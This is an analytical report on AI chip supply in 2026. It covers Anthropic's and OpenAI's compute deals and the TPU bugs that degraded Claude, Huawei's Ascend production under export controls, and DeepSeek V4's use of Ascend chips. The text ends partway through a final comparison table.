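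OpenAI doesn't plan to sell its Jalapeño chips because it expects to need all of them. The chips compete for TSMC's scarce 3 nm wafers, so at least some of them will probably be made in place of other companies' chips.

### Both labs are still short

Anthropic had three kinds of chip in early 2026 but still had to ration access to Claude. It capped how much subscribers could use its coding agent, Claude Code, in any five-hour period, and lowered the cap at busy times of day. On 6 May it doubled the five-hour limits and ended the busy-hour reductions for most subscribers, as Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports.

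This was possible because Anthropic had contracted for the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. These are a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to TechInformed, so they provide at least 220,000 H100e, nearly a fifth of what Anthropic used in December 2025. SpaceX could spare them because its AI division had moved its training to a newer site, as Elon Musk explained in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

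Anthropic, the lab with the most experience of alternative chips, thus turned to Nvidia's when it needed computing power within a month. Most of its new TPUs would arrive in 2027, while the GPUs were already running and its software already worked on them. The deal passes the buyer test for Anthropic but adds nothing to the world's total computing power, since it only transferred the use of existing chips from one customer to another.

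The first SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That capacity wasn't enough, and Anthropic has since signed for more. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term computing power, which its filing describes as much more expensive than long contracts. By comparison, its entire computing bill in the second quarter was $5.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

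Part of the shortage that customers notice comes from how Anthropic divides its chips. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, about $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and its own use of Claude. It could have raised usage limits sooner by doing less research, but a lab competing with rivals is unlikely to choose that. It can also use any new chips for research instead of serving customers, so more supply may raise usage limits less than one would expect.

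OpenAI is short of computing power too. Richard Ho, who runs its hardware programme, told Axios that the company would need Jalapeño, Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras chips. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

### What it costs to run one model on several chips

Anthropic says it manages its chips as one pool, with software that sends each job to the chip that runs it most productively. Building this system "took years and significant investment", according to the filing as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. Each kind of chip needs its own tuned version of Claude, and users should get equally good answers from all of them.

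Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that gave some users worse responses in August and September 2025. One fault, unrelated to the type of chip, sent requests to servers meant for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two faults occurred only on TPUs.

A wrong setting caused one of the TPU faults. The fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English could contain a word of Thai. Anthropic reversed the setting change after eight days.

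The second was much harder to find. To pick the next token, Claude ranks the candidates by probability. It calculates these probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the relevant part of a TPU works in 32 bits, so Google's XLA compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have used the same numbers then used slightly different ones. Suppose one step records the highest probability as 0.4012 and another rounds it to 0.401. A rule that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4012 would then throw out the most probable token.

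In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for some combinations of model and batch size this method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or not depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

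Anthropic has to check every change on every platform. A lab that used only GPUs would have bugs too, but using several platforms made these bugs harder to diagnose, because users on different platforms saw different symptoms at different rates and their complaints seemed contradictory. Anthropic's usual tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token.

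AI is reducing the engineering work. Each new family of models needs new kernels on Jalapeño, and OpenAI's staff used the company's coding agent, Codex, to get three outside models running fast within two months. For selected parts of gpt-oss, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. If this works as well on other chips, smaller labs may be able to use several kinds too. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Business Insider that, for now, only the largest AI companies can afford to switch, and moving training is harder than moving inference.

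### Bargaining power in a shortage

The clearest gain from buying several kinds of chip is a larger and more reliable supply. Anthropic would have had to outbid other buyers to get a million more Nvidia GPUs in 2025 instead of its Trainium chips. A delay to one supplier's next chip also now affects only part of Anthropic's capacity.

Both labs also hope for better prices. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that a credible choice of providers helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline". Moorhead thinks that a customer that can move work among four kinds of chip could weaken Nvidia's pricing power.

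The contracts show little sign of this so far. In September Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion with six partners, and about 80 percent of that either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report. Nvidia's gross margin is still about 75 percent. A threat to switch suppliers is weak when every other supplier is sold out. It could become much stronger if supply catches up with demand, but by then Anthropic will owe fixed payments on contracts it signed during the shortage.

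Those payments are large compared with Anthropic's sales. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, while its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic could easily afford this if it grew fast, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But its customers mostly pay for what they use, and it has to pay for its chips regardless. Anthropic warns in its filing that slow growth could lead to defaults, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

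### Suppliers that are also rivals and investors

Nearly every large supplier has invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Amazon had put in $8 billion by October 2025. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The preview also lists commitments of up to $10 billion from Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares. Google had an option to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Anthropic will probably spend much of this money on the suppliers' chips.

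Broadcom takes on the most unusual risk. Under a $63 billion arrangement announced in October, a new company will borrow money, buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

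Lenders want this protection partly because TPUs are riskier to lease again than GPUs, as an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA points out. A specialised chip can therefore be cheap to buy but harder to finance, unless its maker guarantees the debt.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its filing that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they cut off its computing power or raised the price. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from all three because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. The three companies were also short of capacity themselves, so it's hard to tell whether rivalry or scarcity was the cause. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google*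 offers some evidence that Google isn't withholding chips from its rivals. It reports that demand for TPUs from customers such as Anthropic has been so high that Google's own researchers have had to wait for chips.

Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on the cloud companies. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself, and outside firms provide the buildings and power. The Broadcom leases let it use TPUs without renting them from Google Cloud, although it still depends on Google's design and software. Anthropic also confirmed in August that it was looking into designing its own chip. Either Anthropic or SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, can end their contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

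None of these arrangements protects either lab from disruptions at TSMC. Anthropic's filing lists the company's dependence on chip manufacturing in Taiwan as a significant risk, citing natural disasters, tensions with China and trade restrictions.

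## Huawei's Ascend: how many chips China can make without TSMC

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. About a third of them need foreign memory, and some of those probably contain TSMC dies too. The other million use dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC and memory that probably comes from Chinese factories. Those million chips have as much computing capacity as about 500,000 H100s, or 2 percent of the capacity Nvidia will ship that year.

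US export controls stop Huawei from ordering dies at TSMC or buying advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it needs a Chinese substitute for each. It has largely found one for the dies but not for the memory.

### From the 910B to the 960

Huawei's main accelerators of 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one processor die, and the 910C, which has two. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, announced their successors in September 2025. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. He also repeated that mainland China would stay behind in process nodes for a relatively long time, and said that Huawei therefore had to plan around the nodes it could get.

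The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same dies but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for generating text and for training. The next chip, the 960, was due at the end of 2027, but Huawei now plans to release its first version, the 960DT, three quarters earlier (*Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*, 2026).

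The Ascend specifications below come from Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI and a Turkish report on Huawei's 2026 plans, DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var*. Rubin's 8-bit speed comes from Inc. Russia. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | Available | Peak 8-bit speed | Peak 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
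| Ascend 910B | by 2024 | 560–800 | none | 64 | – |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | about 1,600 | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (plan) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | mid-2027 (plan) | – | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (plan) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
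| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | about 4,500 | about 9,000 | 180 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | about 35,000 | 288 | 22 |

The 950 has a lower peak 8-bit speed than the 910C, at 0.5 H100e compared with 0.8, mainly because Huawei made the dies 40 percent smaller. But the 950 supports 8-bit floating-point and 4-bit formats that the 910C lacks, so it may still be faster for models that use them.

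Rubin does 17.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the 950. Epoch AI expected a gap of that size in 2027, apparently because it assumed the 960 would not arrive until the end of the year. If the 960DT arrives on its new schedule, the gap will be about ninefold for most of 2027.

Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. The 970 should be Huawei's first chip to come near the B200's arithmetic speed, four years after the B200 appeared. The 960DT should read memory faster than the B200 in early 2027, a little over two years after the B200 appeared. Huawei's chips may therefore be closer to Nvidia's in generating text than their arithmetic speed suggests. This depends on a supply of very fast memory, and Huawei has not explained how it will get it.

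### SMIC's processor dies

SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses for its newest nodes, so it prints with deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength and can't print the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits a dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes machine time, and a small misalignment between passes can ruin a die.

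Sources disagree about which SMIC node the 950 uses. Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* both say it is N+3, SMIC's newest. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, reports that a Huawei phone processor is made on N+3. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 yields would be too low for large AI chips.

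The 950 is still most likely made on N+3. TechInsights' objection is a forecast about large dies, and Huawei shrank the 950's dies to about 400 square millimetres, as one would expect if yield were the problem. The 950 does only about 4 percent more 8-bit arithmetic per square millimetre than the 910C, but that doesn't rule out N+3, because the 950 also uses some of its area for new functions. A published teardown of a 950 would be much better evidence.

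N+3 is also closer to 7 nm than to 5 nm. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that N+3 matches the transistor density of TSMC's N6, a late member of the 7 nm family. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

A simple model shows why smaller dies help so much. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is

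$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area and $A$ is the area of the die. SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that rate to both generations of Ascend.

| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die (square millimetres) | 665 | 400 |
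| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share without a defect | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Computing capacity per wafer (H100e) | 6 | 13 |

The weaker chip thus gives Huawei about twice as much computing power from each wafer. Real yields may be higher, because a chipmaker can often switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die.

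Poor yields make the dies expensive. Epoch AI assumes that 60 percent of Nvidia's 800-square-millimetre dies are usable, which implies that TSMC would get about 78 percent usable dies at the 950's size. Each usable die from SMIC would then cost more than twice as much as one from TSMC, even before the extra cost of multipatterning. Huawei can probably afford this, since processor dies make up less than 15 percent of the cost of Nvidia's B200.

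SMIC also seems to have enough capacity. At 25 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would need about 3,600 wafers a month, plus some to cover packaging failures. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC is trying to raise its capacity fivefold to 100,000, which implies that it starts from about 20,000. Even at that lower figure, the 950 would need less than a fifth of SMIC's capacity. Huawei's phone chips and other Chinese designers' chips also need this capacity, but Huawei is building its own factories.

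SMIC is slow, however. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips made at TSMC. When Huawei orders more chips, it therefore has to wait much longer than its rivals to get them.

### Dies and memory from before the controls

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor measure of what China can make alone. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. By their count, it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, so Huawei could have built them all with TSMC's dies even if a quarter of those were wasted. SMIC also made some Ascend dies in those years, so how many came from each company is unknown.

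Physical evidence supports the estimate. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights opened several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by mid-2026.

The memory came largely from Samsung. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million stacks in all. A 910C needs eight, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

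Epoch AI calculates what Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received about 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. The Ascends it had made from the stockpile contained about 6.1 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of packages failed, so making these chips used up 7.6 million.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

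Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. Its smuggling estimate, which it calls highly speculative, rests on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Analysts suspect the jumps came from sales of restricted memory to China.

### HiBL and HiZQ, Huawei's own memory

Huawei now puts what it calls its own HBM in the 950. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, a cheaper and slower type, and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0.

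Epoch AI thinks HiBL, the memory in Huawei's 950PR, is closer to LPDDR than to the usual kind of HBM. LPDDR is a low-power memory common in phones, and the Chinese company CXMT already produces it in large volumes. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Memory closer to LPDDR would explain why the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and why Huawei sells the chip for processing prompts, which slow memory affects least.

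Huawei has not named the manufacturer of HiZQ, but Tom's Hardware says Huawei developed its memory with CXMT. Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's B300, during 2026. CXMT has fallen behind that schedule. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

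This casts doubt on the part of Epoch AI's estimate in which 240,000 of the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026 use HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company. Epoch AI already assumes that these chips have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the advertised 144. If Huawei made none of them, its output for the year would be about 120,000 H100e lower.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

The table gives several estimates of Ascend production. The Bernstein, Bloomberg, US government and Wall Street Journal figures are as Epoch AI cites them.

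| Year | Source | Ascends | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 530,000 H100e (range 450,000–620,000) |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 700,000 | Half 910Cs and half 910Bs |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | – | About 300,000 910Cs |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 | May cover only chips made wholly in China |
| 2026 | SemiAnalysis, in September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM only |
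| 2026 | Huawei, according to the Wall Street Journal | 1.5 million | Expected shipments |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 H100e |

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 looks far too low beside the others, but it was close for chips that use HBM. Epoch AI also expects Chinese HBM to be enough for only about 240,000 Ascends. SemiAnalysis considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, so it did not expect Huawei to use it in half of its chips.

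Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 consists of four groups of chips:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 | 40,000 |

Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a combined computing capacity of 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of that capacity, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone had more than twice the computing capacity of all the Ascends in the table. Huawei's share is slightly higher for memory bandwidth, at roughly 5 percent of Nvidia's total.

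The 750,000 950PRs are Huawei's own reported target. According to Tom's Hardware, the company also expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. That seems too low for 1.5 million chips. It implies about $8,000 per chip, but even the 950PR, the cheapest of the three, sold for about $9,000 at the start of the year. At start-of-year prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in the table would alone bring in $12.5 billion. Huawei may have made its revenue forecast before it raised prices, and it may not deliver many 950DTs until 2027. But the mismatch could also mean that it will sell fewer than 1.5 million chips.

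Ascends made entirely from Chinese parts add to the world's total computing power, because TSMC and the Korean memory makers could not have used those parts for anyone else's accelerators. The old Samsung HBM probably added to it too, since Samsung had struggled to sell that memory to Western chip designers. Newly smuggled HBM gives China more computing power but probably leaves the world with slightly less. The memory in 80,000 950DTs would be enough for about 27,000 B300s, which have the computing power of 68,000 H100s, compared with 40,000 for the 950DTs.

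### A 60 percent price rise

Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by about 60 percent in three months, to about 250,000 yuan ($37,300), according to a Bloomberg report cited in the German article *Huawei-Aktie*. A September 2026 Reuters report, carried in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, puts the increase at 20 to 50 percent in two months, depending on the contract. Both reports give the same new price and differ mainly in the period they cover.

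Reuters' sources blame the cost of HBM. Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy it on the grey market, typically for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. This suggests that at least some of the memory in the 950DT, or in competing chips, still comes from abroad.

Memory costs may not explain the whole price increase. Even at five times the 2026 world average of about $13 a gigabyte, the chip's 144 gigabytes of memory would cost less than $10,000, but its price rose by about $14,000. Strong demand probably explains the rest. A single DeepSeek data centre planned for Inner Mongolia would take at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips, half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

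The older chips became more expensive too. The 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C's from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

The 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200, which has more than four times its 8-bit speed and twice its memory bandwidth. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI had assumed, the 950DT would have matched the B300 in bandwidth per dollar, but at the new price it offers only about half as much. Chinese companies are evidently willing to pay far more per unit of computing power than American ones, which strongly suggests that they are short of it.

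### Joining thousands of chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, the hardware behind the CloudMatrix 384 cloud service, joins up to 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. It does about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack. But Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times as much power, so each operation takes more than twice as much electricity.

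Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. A thousand full systems would hold about 384,000 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei also sells 910Cs in smaller servers, so this fits the higher production estimates.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger, with up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would far exceed its counterparts "across all major metrics", but he compared it only with Nvidia's systems. It does 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, about as many as 4,100 H100s. Google's Ironwood pod, with 9,216 chips, does about as many as 21,000 H100s. Huawei said in September 2026 that the Atlas 950 was already in large-scale commercial use, but it did not plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter, so the first systems may contain 950PRs.

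Connecting so many chips also slows communication between them. Huawei can't let every chip exchange data with any other at full speed, as Nvidia does within a rack, so its network has several levels. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and connects eight groups. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte a second into the network, slightly more than a Blackwell GPU, but data for a distant chip has to share links with other traffic. Engineers can avoid much of the delay by keeping the heaviest exchanges between neighbouring chips. Mixture-of-experts models may suit these systems, because each chip needs to hold only a few of the model's sub-networks.

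The optical links also use a lot of power. For the Atlas 960E, a planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, Huawei has designed new optical units to replace 48,000 ordinary ones. Huawei says they will save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

Most published performance figures come from Huawei itself, and some describe systems it had not yet built. In 2025 Xu said an Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. The Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would train at only about 80 percent of a 910C's speed. The projected gain for inference was 26.5-fold, or about 24 percent more per chip, with the help of 4-bit arithmetic. In a simulation by Huawei's own laboratory, a 100,000-chip cluster achieved 2.75 times as high a share of its peak speed in training when it was built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers.

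Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area but thinks there is too little evidence from real workloads to say how much these systems make up for the weaker chips. Huawei has not published how much data can cross the whole network at once, which outsiders would need to know to judge the design. Huawei's CANN software is also less mature than CUDA, its Nvidia counterpart, so customers probably get a smaller share of peak speed from Huawei's chips than they would from Nvidia's.

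### Cambricon and the other Chinese makers

Cambricon, the best known of Huawei's Chinese rivals, aims to produce 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than four times its 2025 sales, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI. If all of them were its current chip, the Siyuan 590, they would add only 130,000 H100e. Its next chip, the 690, should be faster, but Cambricon had not launched it by September. Smaller makers include MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, whose 2026 shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, doubled to 100,000 chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that Chinese chip suppliers will have 56 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, with another 23 percent going to chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. Huawei's rivals compete with it for scarce HBM, which means much of their output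 will probably replace Ascends rather than add to them.

### Whether more memory would close the gap

Once the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone, Huawei's output of HBM-based chips will depend mainly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM would support only enough Ascends in 2028 to provide about 1 million H100e of computing power, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

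Over those two years, Huawei should narrow the gap in memory but fall further behind in computing capacity per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing capacity per gigabyte, so its total output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much HBM but 9 times as much computing capacity per gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

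Bringing the 960DT forward does little to ease the HBM shortage. It has twice the 8-bit speed of a 144-gigabyte 950DT but also twice the memory, so a given supply of HBM provides the same computing capacity with either chip. The 970 would double the computing capacity per gigabyte of HBM. The 960PR would also do much more arithmetic per gigabyte, but its low memory bandwidth makes it poorly suited to generating text. Chips that do more arithmetic per gigabyte also need more silicon, so SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit instead.

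Even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario where China greatly expands its memory industry, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is a lot by today's standards, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

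In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. Huawei is starting with phone chips and does not plan to use it in an Ascend until 2030. Yield is again the main difficulty, because both layers have to work. At the defect rate used above, about half the stacks made from two untested phone dies would work, but only about one in eight stacks made from two untested dies the size of the 950's would.

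## DeepSeek V4 and the use of Ascend chips for training and inference

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that publishes its models' weights, released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026. It probably did most of the training on Nvidia chips, although some news reports said it trained the models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Ascend chips have since become important for running DeepSeek's models.

### What V4 is and which chips trained it

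V4 comes in two sizes, according to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek launched in September, is a different model with 552 billion weights, according to NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*.

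DeepSeek's description of its training set-up covers the data, batch sizes and learning rates but not the chips, and press accounts disagree about which chips it used. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4, and Tom's Hardware reported that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. This narrower claim is the most believable, because Huawei had every reason to claim more if it could.

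The technical details also suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. The training used 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the Ascend 910C lacks. The Ascend 950 supports it but only became available in early 2026, when most of the training was probably over. DeepSeek also says it made part of the training calculation repeatable by giving each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor, a building block of Nvidia GPUs) its own storage. DeepSeek trained its previous large model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, but it has not disclosed the number and type of Nvidia chips used for V4.

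DeepSeek planned to serve V4 on Ascend chips. According to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, DeepSeek warned at launch that V4's throughput would stay limited until Huawei shipped large 950PR systems in the second half of the year.

### Why these models suit Ascend for inference

V4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of V4-Pro has 384 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through six of them, plus one that all tokens share. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 98 billion, compared with 3.2 trillion if every weight were active. But the server still has to store all the weights, because the next token may use different experts.

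V4-Pro therefore needs a lot of memory and fairly little arithmetic. That suits the Ascend 950DT, which trails Nvidia's B200 by much less in memory than in arithmetic speed.

Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves both the memory a model needs and the time a chip spends reading it. On the 910C, 8-bit weights have to be integers, as they are in SGLang's instructions for V4-Flash. Integers are evenly spaced, so if a group of numbers runs up to 127 in steps of 1, 0.3 is rounded to 0. Floating-point numbers have finer steps near zero. Integers work well enough for inference because the weights no longer change, so engineers can choose a suitable scale for each group and check the model's answers. In training, the numbers keep changing and cover a much wider range.

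A large model's experts sit on many chips, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek wrote software that processes the experts in small groups and transfers the tokens for one group while the chip calculates for another. It tested this on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with software that did not combine the steps. The calculation can hide the transfers completely if

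$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144$$

Here $C$ is the chip's operations per second and $B$ is the number of bytes per second its links carry. Sending one token to one expert takes $6hd$ operations and $3h$ bytes, where $h$ is how many numbers represent the token and $d$ is the width of the expert, which is 3,072 in V4-Pro. By this formula, a 950DT needs links that carry about 160 gigabytes a second, and its links carry about 1,000. A B200 needs about 730. The network is less of a bottleneck for the 950DT because the chip computes slowly.

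### CANN and DeepSeek's software for the 950DT

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, includes a library of ready-made kernels, a compiler, and HCCL, which moves data between chips. An add-on called torch_npu passes PyTorch's operations to CANN's kernels. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that the Ascend version of vLLM, a program for serving models, is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features, a sign that CANN is less mature than CUDA.

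DeepSeek has written much of the missing Ascend software itself, with Huawei's help. On 30 September it released Ascend libraries for matrix multiplication and communication, as Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* reports. The matrix library has the same programming interface as DeepSeek's Nvidia version. DeepSeek also added support for the Ascend 950 to TileLang, a language for writing kernels that can run on several makers' chips. In October it published DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service. It improved DeepInfer's Ascend version in late November and released the production code on 1 December.

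TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that these improvements raised text generation with V4.1-Flash from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second per chip. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32, so each chip holds half as many experts and reads fewer weights at each step. This leaves more of its bandwidth for users' conversations.

The table compares the 950DT with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The first two rows are specifications, and the others use DeepSeek's results for V4.1-Flash.

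| Measure | 950DT as a share of Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 22% |
| Memory bandwidth | 50% |
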